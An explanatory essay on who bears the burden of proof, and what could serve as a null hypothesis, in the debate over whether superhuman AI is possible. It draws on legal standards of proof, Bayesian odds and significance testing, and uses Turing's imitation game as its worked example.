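# Burden of proof and null hypotheses in the debate on whether superhuman AI is possible

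## What superhuman AI means and in what sense it might be possible

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that at least matches people at virtually all intellectual tasks and clearly surpasses the best of them at some. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since at least 1950 over how far machines can go, and a good part of the argument concerns who bears the burden of proof, the obligation to supply evidence. Some hold that superhuman AI is an extraordinary claim, so whoever makes it must demonstrate it. Others reply that the brain is a physical system that already produces thought, so anyone who asserts a barrier to machines must identify it. People in the debate also use the statistical term "null hypothesis", often loosely, for whatever view stands until someone overturns it.

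Burden of proof and null hypotheses are not much use while the claim that superhuman AI is possible remains vague. The meaning of "superhuman" depends on which humans the AI is compared with, and "possible" has several meanings that people in this debate tend to conflate.

### Which humans?

The British statistician I. J. Good gave an early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because the machine must surpass every individual at everything, it must beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. The definition in effect compares it with the best person in each field, but not with groups of people.

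The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same comparison explicitly in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social ability and wisdom to creativity in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom also left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, so a critic who grants that a machine could do all the work but denies that it would feel anything has not denied that superhuman AI is possible in this sense.

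Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in virtually every intellectual domain. The bar for superhuman AI is a good deal lower, and resembles the one in *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts counts a set of AI systems as superhuman if together they reach human level at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass it at some. No single program has to do everything, but AI Impacts defines "human level" strictly, as doing each task as well as the most proficient person and for no more than that person's labour would cost.

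This is a problem for anyone who cites a single brain as proof that human-level intelligence exists, because no one brain performs at the level of every other brain on every task. A single brain doesn't rule out the possibility that a machine able to do any career would have to store far more than a brain does and would cost far more to run. AI Impacts therefore appeals to the whole human population, which does contain someone able to do each task at the top human level, and counts only that person's labour for the task. That seems a fair way to count, but it makes the existence proof all of humanity, which is much larger than a brain.

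Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across the board, and several authors who seem to be arguing about superhuman AI are really arguing about AGI. Some use the term for less. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses it for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The paper reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. This is far above Bostrom's definition, and superhuman AI falls somewhere between the paper's two terms. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, sets a much lower bar and applies "superintelligence" even to systems that only match human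 performance across a broad range of tasks. Someone could therefore consistently think that superintelligence as the bill defines it is close, while considering it unattainable in the DeepMind sense.

Superhuman AI must match people in nearly every domain and surpass the best of them in at least one. The second condition is easy to meet, so the remaining dispute is about the first. Genewein and colleagues note that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is superhuman in its single domain, and they describe current AI models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI.

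Two recent papers object that breadth of this kind has no clear meaning. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human level" lacks a well-defined reference point because people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools, and that human competence is tied to a narrow range of tasks. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also doubt that humans are truly general, and suggest that a better goal is AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. Both objections count against AGI as a theoretical property more than against superhuman AI. Comparing AI with the best human at each task avoids most of the problem of choosing which human to use, and the tasks can be the ones humans do, even if that range is narrow.

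Tools make the comparison harder, because people perform better with better tools, and AI might be one of those tools. Genewein and colleagues observe that humans could in theory always match a superintelligence by building one and using it, so they compare AI with humans limited to the technology of 2010. The exact year hardly matters, but without a cutoff no machine could ever count as surpassing people.

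### Grades of possibility

The word "cannot" also has several senses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists sentences that illustrate them. Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature forbids it. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because engineers have not built planes that fast. A person can accept such a statement in one sense and reject it in another without contradiction. Four senses matter most for machines and intelligence.

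- Something is logically possible if it is free of contradiction, or, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consistent with the laws of logic. A machine that beats a perfect player at tic-tac-toe fails even this test, since perfect play never loses. This is one reason to require superiority at some tasks only.
- Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. The encyclopedia's entry *The Epistemology of Modality* gives the example of a train travelling at 150 miles an hour, which the laws of physics permit whether or not anyone ever lays the track.
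- Something is technically possible in principle if human engineers could achieve it, given enough time and resources, with no deadline.
- Something is technically possible by a date if they could achieve it by then, starting from where they are now.

Each grade implies the ones above it in the list. Whatever engineers can achieve by 2035 is achievable in principle, and whatever is achievable in principle is allowed by the laws of nature. The reverse holds for denials. A proof that physics forbids superhuman AI would show that engineers cannot build it by any date, but a failure to build it by 2035 would not show that physics forbids it.

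The step from the second grade to the third is the one people most often take without noticing, and an example from AI Impacts shows how it can fail. A waterfall whose water is in exactly the configuration of Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes is physically possible, because the Falls have just done it. Yet nobody knows how to make it happen again, and perhaps nobody ever will. AI Impacts gives two reasons. First, the words "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" pick out one arrangement of water, but no one can turn them into a usable description of where all the water must go. Second, even with that description, placing the water would take impossibly fine control, since small errors would grow until the copy flowed quite differently from the original.

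AI Impacts thinks that neither difficulty applies to superhuman AI, and that physical possibility therefore strongly suggests feasibility here, unless there is some other defeater, meaning a specific fact that blocks an inference which would otherwise hold. Restoring the waterfall requires one exact configuration, whereas any system that performs well enough would count as superhuman AI. But people may be unable to achieve a goal even when many outcomes would satisfy it. A footnote on the same page mentions such a case, the hash function, which is a procedure that turns any file into a short string of digits. Running it takes an instant, but for a well-designed one nobody knows a practical way to find a file that produces a given string, even though a great many files would do and anyone can check a candidate at once. Human parents produce intelligent brains all the time, which is encouraging,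 but as AI Impacts concedes, it does not follow that people can deliberately build an intelligence that is not a human brain.

Philosophers also recognize epistemic possibility, which is separate from these grades. Something is epistemically possible if the available evidence does not rule it out. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone who says that Fred cannot be the killer means that the evidence clears him. When Genewein and colleagues write that continued acceleration of AI "cannot be ruled out", they describe the state of the evidence and make no claim about what physics or engineering permits. In an argument over burdens of proof, people can easily mistake "you have not shown that it is impossible" for "it is possible", even though the first may be true of something that an undiscovered law of nature forbids.

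Whether superhuman AI is feasible is a separate question from whether anyone will or should build it. Good reports that B. V. Bowden, on British television in August 1962, called it pointless to build a machine only as intelligent as a person, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. In objecting to the cost, Bowden granted that such a machine was possible. Good replied that if someone could build it at all, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost.

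### One machine or every machine

Underneath the definitions, the two sides make claims of different logical shape. Let S(x) mean that x is superhuman, and let x range over all the machines that are possible in whichever sense is at issue. Then the proponent asserts

∃x S(x): some possible machine is superhuman,

and the opponent asserts

∀x ¬S(x): no possible machine is.

A single working system would prove the existential claim that superhuman AI is possible. The negation of that claim is universal, since it covers every possible design, including those nobody has thought of. It therefore can't be proved by listing systems that fall short.

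A universal denial can be probable, or even provable, when it follows from a general theory. Physicists are confident that nothing travels faster than light because they derived that limit from a theory that covers all objects, not because they timed every one. The claim that no AI can be superhuman needs a principle of that kind. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Fox (2024) recalls past predictions that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top-ranked professional at Go, all of which proved false. He then names two limits that he thinks hold for every machine: none will break the laws of physics, and none will compute a function that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) cannot compute. Both limits rest on general theory, but neither puts machines below people unless people can themselves break the laws of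 physics or compute such a function.

Proving the existential claim by example would require showing that a system matches people at virtually all intellectual tasks. Winning at Go would not be enough. A critic who finds one task that machines will never do has not yet refuted the possibility of superhuman AI either, because "virtually all" allows exceptions.

The claim that every machine has someone who can beat it can also be confused with the much stronger claim that someone can beat every machine. Only the weaker claim follows from finding a flaw in each machine as it comes along. The mathematician Alan Turing noticed this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), while answering an argument from mathematical logic. He allowed that for any given machine there might be a cleverer man, but there might then be another machine cleverer than that man, and so on.

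Adding a date lets people test both "some machine will do it by 2050" and "no machine will do it by 2050" by waiting. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions hidden players in writing and tries to tell machine from human. Turing asked whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well" in the game, which is an existential question with no deadline. He then forecast that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment.

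### Disagreements that are not disagreements

Many apparent contradictions in this debate disappear once it is clear what sense of "possible" each speaker has in mind. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had planned, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Later writers turned her remark into the objection that no machine can do anything new, which directly contradicts Turing. But the physicist Douglas Hartree, whom Turing quotes, read her as describing the machines built or planned in her day, and thought it an open question whether a machine could in principle think for itself. Turing said he thoroughly agreed with Hartree. Lovelace's statement was about what one design could do and Turing's was about what some possible computer could do, so both may be true.

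The other example comes from a current report, in which Genewein and colleagues hold two views that would be on opposite sides of a public debate. They think AI, taken as collectives of systems, is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, and they also think progress under the current paradigm may run into its limits by the end of the decade. The first view is about what is possible in principle and the second is about timing, so a sceptic who argues only for the second has given no reason to doubt the first.

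The argument is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing's 1950 paper already listed nine objections to thinking machines, including the theological objection, the arguments from mathematical logic and from consciousness, Lovelace's objection, and claims that a machine will never do some particular thing, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He remarked that people usually offer no support for these last claims, and suspected that they generalise from the clumsy machines they have seen. He also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments of his own, and had therefore taken pains to point out the fallacies in contrary views. Good moved the discussion from machines that equal people to machines that far surpass them. In the 1990s Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. In 2016 and 2017 a dispute in Gothenburg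 was about which side had the burden of proof, and in 2022 AI Impacts set out a step-by-step case that included an argument that there is room above human performance. By 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind were treating human-level AI as a starting point and asking what might come after it, while two members of Congress wanted to make building it a crime.

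## What a burden of proof is and what decides who bears it

Courts have the most fully developed rules about burdens of proof because they have to decide cases even when the evidence is unclear. A court cannot end its work with a "maybe", as the philosopher Lewis Ross notes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, so it needs to know in advance who loses if neither side proves its case. People who argue about superhuman AI have borrowed this legal vocabulary, though they are under no such pressure to decide.

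### Burdens in court

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore explained the burden of proof with an everyday example, which Walton and Macagno (2010) discuss in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*. A owns property and wants M to invest in it, while B wants M to stay out. M will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable. If nobody says anything, M does nothing and B gets his way, so A carries what Wigmore called "the risk of nonpersuasion". B doesn't have to prove that the investment is bad, but he would be unwise to keep quiet, since he can't tell how weak an argument might persuade M.

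Lawyers divide the burden of proof into parts. The burden of persuasion is the obligation to convince the judge or jury by the end of the trial, and it stays with the same party throughout. The burden of production is the obligation to offer some evidence on an issue, and it can pass between the parties. Walton and Macagno also describe a tactical burden, which falls on whoever is likely to lose the issue unless they produce more evidence. When someone in an ordinary argument says the burden has shifted, they often mean only this tactical burden. They have made a point that deserves an answer, but they may still be far from proving their case.

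A presumption is something that a court takes as true until someone offers evidence against it. For example, courts presume that a properly posted letter arrived. Under the US federal *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (1975), the party who disputes a presumption must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion stays with the party who had it originally, so the presumption doesn't decide who wins once that evidence has been produced.

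A burden of proof also needs a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence has to be. Most civil claims only have to be more likely than not, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger (1979) chose a standard between these two for committing people to mental hospitals against their will, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain to meet the criminal standard.

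The choice of a standard of proof can decide a case. In 1967 a New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge agreed that the proof might not meet the criminal standard, but a state law required only the civil one. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision in *In re Winship* (1970), in which Justice Brennan wrote that a child facing years of confinement was entitled to the criminal standard. Justice Harlan, who agreed, explained that a stricter standard frees more guilty people but convicts fewer innocent ones, so the choice of standard should depend on how bad each mistake is.

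This reasoning can be put into a formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives by comparing the expected costs of the two mistakes. If p is the probability of guilt given the evidence, a court should convict when

p / (1 − p) > (cost of convicting an innocent person) / (cost of acquitting a guilty one).

If wrongly ruling for one side is as bad as wrongly ruling for the other, the threshold for proof is a probability of 50%, which fits the civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 90%. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is about 91%.

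Some legal scholars deny that a high probability is enough for proof. Suppose a rodeo has 1,000 spectators and only 499 of them paid. Any spectator picked at random probably didn't pay, yet it seems wrong for the organisers to win a lawsuit against that person on the numbers alone. A similar worry applies to the argument that some supposed barrier to AI must be illusory because most earlier ones were. The record of failed barriers is a reason to doubt a new one at the outset, but it has no bearing on the particular argument for it.

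The law has no general formula for who should bear the burden either. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, parents challenged a school's special education programme under a statute that didn't assign the burden of proof. The Supreme Court therefore began from the default that plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims, according to JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling [US SC]* (2005), and it noted that the default has exceptions. Justice Stevens (2005) agreed with the result but remarked that "no single principle or rule solves all cases". *Allocation of Burdens* (2018), a section of an American evidence textbook, lists the considerations that courts use: policy, probabilities, which side has access to the evidence, and perhaps convenience.

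### Evidential and prudential burdens

Outside the courts, the most useful analysis comes from two philosophers who study pseudoscience. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, distinguish an evidential burden, which depends on how plausible a claim is beforehand, from a prudential burden, which also depends on how costly each kind of mistake would be. A false positive is accepting a claim that is false, and a false negative is rejecting one that is true. (Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors. Pigliucci and Boudry swap the two descriptions at one point, although their examples use them correctly.)

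One question can raise both burdens. If scientists only want to know whether a food additive is harmful, the burden is evidential. If a government has to decide whether to allow it, the burden becomes prudential, because wrongly approving a poison may be much worse than wrongly banning a harmless additive. Smoke alarm designers likewise accept many false alarms to avoid missing a fire, while criminal courts accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions.

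The evidential burden has a simple mathematical form. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Someone who gives a claim a prior probability of 1% starts with odds of 1 to 99. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. Reaching 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, requires a likelihood ratio of 19 × 99, or about 1,900. The table shows the ratio needed for several prior probabilities.

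| Prior probability | Ratio needed for 50% | Ratio needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 19 |
| 10% | 9 | 171 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,881 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 18,981 |

The astronomer Carl Sagan's saying that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is right in that a claim with a low prior needs much stronger evidence. That evidence can consist of several unspectacular findings, because the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Three independent observations, each about 12.5 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, are enough to raise the claim's probability from 1% to 95%. No evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, so Pigliucci and Boudry reserve zero for claims that are logically incoherent.

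The court's formula also applies to a prudential burden, but the harms from the two errors are different. Suppose that missing a real danger does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. If p is the probability that the danger is real, ignoring the warning has an expected harm of 100p and acting on it has an expected harm of 1 − p, so acting is better whenever p is above 1/101, or roughly 1%. Someone could therefore think a danger is 95% likely to be imaginary and still be right to take precautions. This assumes that the precautions work. If they prevented only half the damage, the threshold would be about 2%.

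The burden of proof depends on how plausible a claim is to begin with, as well as on the consequences of being wrong. Pigliucci and Boudry give the example of whether mobile phones cause cancer. They argue that we have to ask how plausible it is that such weak radiation causes cancer, because otherwise every imaginable danger would call for precautions. People may also disagree about the consequences. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal damnation, but whether God would punish disbelief is part of the dispute.

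The claim that superhuman AI is possible can therefore carry a different burden of proof from the claim that governments should prepare for it. A 5% chance might be enough to justify preparing, but it would be a poor reason to believe that superhuman AI is possible. The case for preparing also needs the premise that superhuman AI would be dangerous, and it depends on how much expense and disruption the preparations would cause. A modest research programme and a worldwide ban on AI development would have quite different thresholds.

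### Burdens that stay and burdens that move

Pigliucci and Boudry also distinguish global from local burdens. A global burden concerns what someone ultimately wants to establish, and it is fixed for the whole debate. A local burden concerns one step in the argument, and it moves as people make and challenge claims. For example, a prosecutor bears the burden of proving guilt throughout the trial, but if she suggests that a defence witness has financial ties to the defendant, she has to support that too.

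Walton and Macagno define a global burden of proof by the participants, the thesis that each must prove or cast doubt on, and the standard of proof. They stress that participants should agree on the issue at the start, because otherwise they can pass the burden back and forth forever. They also distinguish a dispute, in which two people defend opposite theses and each has something to prove, from a dissent, which is easily confused with it but in which one person has a thesis and the other only doubts it.

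A sceptic who says "nobody has shown that superhuman AI is possible" is dissenting and doesn't need to identify a barrier, but one who says "superhuman AI is impossible" has a thesis and needs to argue for it. Inferring the second statement from the first is a mistake. Proponents make the reverse mistake when they treat the lack of a proof that superhuman AI is impossible as proof that it is possible.

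Pigliucci and Boudry say that global burdens are fixed throughout a discussion, but also that the global burden on climate change has shifted from scientists to those who deny that humans are causing it. The two claims are consistent if a debate ends once someone has met the global burden. Anyone who reopens the question is then starting a new debate, in which the old conclusion is part of the background knowledge.

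### Popular rules for assigning the burden

Probably the most common rule is that the burden lies on whoever makes the positive claim. Pigliucci and Boudry reject it, because anyone can restate a positive claim as a negative one. For example, "some possible machine is superhuman" means the same as "not every possible machine falls short of being superhuman". The sceptic's position can also be stated as a positive claim, that there is a barrier no machine can pass. The rule can also give the wrong result when it is clear which claim is positive. Historians make the positive claim that the Nazis used Zyklon B in the concentration camps, but the evidence is so strong that the burden is on those who deny it.

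The only remaining reason for the rule is practical, which is that some claims are harder to prove than others. One spaceship would prove that aliens visit the Earth, whereas proving that they never do would require watching the whole planet all the time. It is reasonable not to demand impossible proof from an opponent, but the difficulty of disproving a claim doesn't make it any less probable.

Another popular rule puts the burden on whoever makes an extraordinary claim. This comes closest to the evidential burden, as long as "extraordinary" means improbable given what people already know. The word can also mean unfamiliar or momentous. Superhuman AI would certainly be momentous, which matters to a prudential burden, but a momentous claim can still be likely. Pigliucci and Boudry themselves say that Sagan's saying is of little use without criteria for when a claim is extraordinary.

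A third rule gives the burden to whoever challenges received opinion. If one person says that 2 + 2 = 5 and another says that it is 4, the first has to argue for their answer. *Burden Of Proof* (1998), a conference paper about French television debates on astrology and the paranormal, accepts this as the general principle but points out that received opinion varies with the audience. A panel of astrologers would assign the burden differently from a panel of physicists. The debaters also disagreed about what counted as received opinion. Believers claimed that experiments abroad had already established telepathy, so sceptics had to find the errors in them. Others proposed new rules. One self-described magus said that the burden should fall on the more competent party, in this case the professor he was debating.

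The same paper describes Galileo's argument that the Church should have to refute Copernicus, because people who think an argument is wrong are better at finding its flaws than people who believe it. He was right that the Earth moves, but this doesn't show that he was right about the burden. A fair rule will sometimes favour a false view for a while, just as a fair trial sometimes acquits a guilty person. Relying on received opinion about AI is a problem because opinion differs between professions and has changed over time, so people making the same claim could bear the burden in one profession or period but not in another.

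It is sensible to expect anyone who asserts something to give reasons when asked, including the person who replies "that's impossible". Some people instead give the burden to whoever speaks first. But the order of speaking isn't a reason to believe or doubt a claim. If it were, superhuman AI would be more or less credible depending on who started the conversation.

*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* quotes the philosopher William Lycan's rule that a theorist who calls something impossible when it is not obviously so "owes us an argument". This seems fair, and it supports those who ask sceptics to name the barrier. But it doesn't follow that we should presume the thing possible until someone gives that argument. Take an untested odd number of a thousand digits, chosen at random. Neither its being prime nor its not being prime is obviously impossible, but arithmetic rules out one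 of them. Under Lycan's rule, anyone who excludes either owes an argument, so the rule gives no default. Background knowledge gives us reason to presume that the number is not prime, because only about one in 1,150 such numbers is.

### When absence of evidence counts

An argument from ignorance treats the lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it, or the lack of evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Textbooks usually call this a fallacy. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare two examples. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a terrible argument, but "this drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects" may be a good one. Both rely on negative evidence, but their strength depends on how plausible the conclusion was to begin with and how likely the search was to find contrary evidence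 if there was any.

Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of being toxic, and a trial never reports harm from a safe drug. If the trial would detect a toxic drug 90% of the time, finding no harm lowers the probability of toxicity to about 9%, because that result is ten times as likely for a safe drug as for a toxic one. If the trial would detect a toxic drug only 10% of the time, finding no harm lowers the probability only to about 47%.

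An omission from a source can also be informative if the source is complete. If a railway timetable doesn't list Hatfield as a stop, the train almost certainly doesn't stop there. Hahn and colleagues add an example in which silence supports a positive conclusion. The organiser of a staff picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This means Smith is coming if everybody has replied, but it means nothing if nobody has replied yet.

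People seem to reason roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate, from 0 to 10, how convincing short arguments should be. Positive arguments averaged 4.53, slightly higher than the 4.27 for negative ones. Replacing an unreliable source with a reliable one raised the average from 3.21 to 5.58. The participants rated other people's opinions in invented dialogues, so the experiment is better evidence of how convincing people find arguments than of which arguments are correct.

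Pigliucci and Boudry reach a similar conclusion from real disputes. If aliens had been visiting the Earth regularly for decades, someone should have a clear photograph by now, so the lack of one counts against the visits. Gaps in the fossil record hardly count against evolution, because fossils form so rarely that biologists expect gaps. The harm a mistake would do can also matter. Senator Joseph McCarthy accused someone of Communist connections because nothing in the files disproved them. A biologist who assumes that a new species uses DNA, since nothing suggests otherwise, argues in the same way, but she has excellent background evidence and her mistake would not ruin an innocent person.

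Both sides of the AI debate use arguments of this kind. No machine had matched people at everything by 1950, but this was almost no evidence about whether one could, since nobody would have expected the computers of the time to succeed. A failure is stronger evidence of impossibility if the people who tried had everything they supposedly needed. Likewise, the fact that nobody has found a barrier supports the possibility of superhuman AI only to the extent that people have looked in the right places and would have recognised one.

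### Whether the idea makes sense outside a court

*Burden of Proof* (2010), a blog post written in reply to Pigliucci, argues that the term is a figure of speech outside courtrooms and formal debates. Courts have limited time, a judge, and a need for a definite winner, so they use rules about who bears the burden. An ordinary argument has none of these features, and no logical feature of a position determines who has to prove it. People can still agree to adopt such rules, but the right rule depends on what they are trying to do.

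In *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) give a related reason for doubt. A court must decide, so it needs a threshold of confidence. A discussion often aims only to make people more or less confident, and it may not matter whether their confidence passes any particular level. Hahn and colleagues had already complained in their 2005 paper that accusing someone of "shifting the burden of proof" labels an argument as weak without explaining what is wrong with it.

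Walton and Macagno answer that legal and everyday arguments share a structure, and that nobody could tell whether a point was relevant without some idea of what each side has to prove. I think Pigliucci and Boudry's account gives a better answer, because claims have prior probabilities and mistakes have consequences whether or not there is a judge. Saying that someone bears an evidential burden means that their claim starts out improbable, and saying that they bear a prudential burden means that acting on their claim, if it is wrong, would be the worse mistake. Both statements can be true or false, and people can argue about them. This concedes to the critics that anyone who states a prior, a likelihood ratio and how bad each mistake would be doesn't also need to mention burdens.

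The account then needs some way to choose the prior. Otherwise, a believer in flying saucers could put the burden on astronomers by declaring that alien visits are probable. Pigliucci and Boudry want priors to come from shared background knowledge and, where no objective figures exist, from agreement among the relevant experts. To the objection that ufologists also consider themselves experts, they reply that ufologists haven't convinced the scientific community of their expertise, so only the established scientists count.

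Using expert opinion as the prior may be good enough for flying saucers, but it is much less helpful for superhuman AI. AI researchers, neuroscientists, physicists and philosophers of mind all belong to established disciplines, and each group knows something relevant that the others mostly don't. AI researchers know the machines best, but they may have entered the field because they already believed in its prospects. Many also have money at stake, a kind of conflict of interest that Pigliucci and Boudry treat as a reason to distrust a witness. Nobody has experience of building a superhuman AI. And the experts have already heard the main arguments, so using their present opinion as the prior and then adding those arguments would count them twice.

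For questions on which experts are silent, Pigliucci and Boudry suggest in a footnote that the burden falls on whoever makes a "new or interesting claim". But what seems new depends on the audience. Someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that superhuman AI is possible needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 to become 95% confident, while someone who starts at 1% needs a ratio of about 1,900. The two could reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree about whether the proponents had met their burden. To make progress, they would have to discuss why their starting probabilities differ.

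## What a null hypothesis is and what could serve as one here

In statistics, researchers keep a null hypothesis unless the data count strongly against it. This may appeal to people who start from different prior probabilities, because a null hypothesis seems to offer a starting point that doesn't depend on anyone's prior. In debates about AI, "the null hypothesis is that machines can't do it" often means little more than "I'll assume they can't until someone changes my mind". The statistical meaning is stricter, and few claims about superhuman AI satisfy it.

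### Significance tests

The statistician Ronald Fisher developed and promoted tests of significance from 1925 onwards. *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?* (Perezgonzalez, 2015) breaks Fisher's method into five steps. The researcher chooses a test, states a null hypothesis, calculates how probable the results would be if it were true, decides whether they are improbable enough to be significant, and interprets them. The null hypothesis has to be exact, such as "the difference between the two averages is zero", or the researcher couldn't calculate that probability. It is called "null" because the researcher aims to nullify it.

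Turing's imitation game makes a convenient example. Suppose that in each of 20 sessions an interrogator questions one person and one machine, and then guesses which is the machine. The null hypothesis is that interrogators can't tell them apart, so each guess has a 50% chance of being right. The number of right guesses then has the same distribution as the number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin:

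P(k right guesses) = C(20, k) / 2²⁰,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k sessions out of 20. Suppose the interrogators are right 15 times. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null is true. Here it is the chance of 15 or more right guesses, about 2.1%, which is below the conventional 5% level. Fisher would conclude that either something rare has happened or the null doesn't explain the result well. He didn't treat 5% as a rigid line, and he wanted researchers to combine significant and non-significant results from related studies.

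Many people take the p-value to be the probability that the null is true, which is the first mistake listed in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The p-value is calculated by assuming the null, so it can't show how probable the null is. Finding that probability requires a prior.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson turned the test into a rule for making decisions. They added an alternative hypothesis with a definite effect size and fixed two error rates in advance. Alpha is the long-run rate of rejecting the null when it is true, and beta is the rate of failing to reject it when the alternative is true. The power of a test is 1 − beta, its chance of detecting an effect of the stated size.

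Turing predicted that the average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right, so a 70% chance can serve as the alternative hypothesis in the example. If researchers reject the null at 15 or more right guesses out of 20, alpha is 2.1%. But interrogators with a true 70% chance would reach 15 only about 42% of the time, so the test would usually fail to detect their ability. With 100 sessions and a threshold of 59 right guesses, alpha is 4.4% and the power is about 99%.

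### Failing to reject a null

If the interrogators are right only 12 times out of 20, the p-value is 25%, so the researchers don't reject the null, but they haven't shown that the machine is indistinguishable from a person. The chance of exactly 12 right guesses is 12.0% if interrogators are guessing blindly and 11.4% if they have Turing's 70% chance of being right. The likelihood ratio is only 1.05 in favour of blind guessing, so the experiment hardly helps to choose between the two hypotheses.

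About half of scientific papers wrongly report a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, according to Halsey (2025) in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. Neyman wrote of "accepting" a hypothesis, but *Statistical significance and its critics* explains that he meant this only as shorthand for not rejecting it. Researchers can reasonably act as if a null were true when they know their test would probably have detected a real effect. *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing* points out that researchers who never calculate their study's power don't know how often they would be wrong to act as if the null were true.

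Researchers can find evidence for a null by using a method designed for it, such as comparing how probable the data are under the null and under a specific alternative, as above. Halsey cites a proposal to count a likelihood ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong.

These benchmarks are useful for judging a common argument for scepticism, that decades of work had produced no superhuman machine. Consider the evidence in the year 2000. If superhuman AI is impossible, the probability that nobody had built it by then is 1. Suppose that, if it is possible, the probability was still 0.98, because the computers of the 20th century were slow and few people understood how to program them to learn. The likelihood ratio in favour of impossibility is then

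1 / 0.98 ≈ 1.02.

Someone who had thought there was a 50% chance that superhuman AI is possible should have lowered it to 49.5%. Counting each year as a new failure doesn't strengthen the argument, since the 0.98 already covers all the years up to 2000.

The figure of 0.98 is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. With 0.9, the ratio is 1.11. For the ratio to reach even 8, the probability would have to be 0.125, so someone would have to have been 87.5% sure that people would build superhuman AI by 2000 if it was possible at all. Some early researchers were very optimistic, but the failure of their forecasts is at least as good a reason to think they misjudged the difficulty as to think superhuman AI is impossible.

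### Four candidates

In the statistical sense, a null hypothesis about AI has to specify a probability distribution for something observable. Four claims seem like natural candidates, and they lead to different default positions.

If the null hypothesis, or default assumption, is that superhuman AI is impossible, the probability of ever seeing a superhuman machine is 0. But this hypothesis doesn't assign probabilities to anything short of one. AI could score 20% or 95% on a mathematics test, and improve slowly or quickly, without contradicting it. Only a superhuman machine could refute it, so partial progress can't be used to test it.

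This candidate sounds like a typical null because it denies that something exists. Weissman's *Epistemological Peeves* shows how misleading this can be with the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists' best theory predicted before anyone had detected it. In the search for it, "There is no new particle in this energy range" and "the whole structure of particle physics needs to be turned upside-down" were the same hypothesis, though the first sounds like a good null and the second like a wild claim. Similarly, "no machine can exceed humans" is the same claim as "there is a barrier that no machine can pass", though it sounds more modest.

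A second possible null is that brains and computers do not differ in what they can compute. Under this default, no difference in computing ability would prevent a machine from matching a person, although the machine's cost and whether it could do better than a person are left open. This null resembles the "zero difference" of a textbook test, but it is a claim about what is computable and gives no distribution for the performance of the programs people have written so far. For example, a bad chess program doesn't show that the computer running it can't play chess well.

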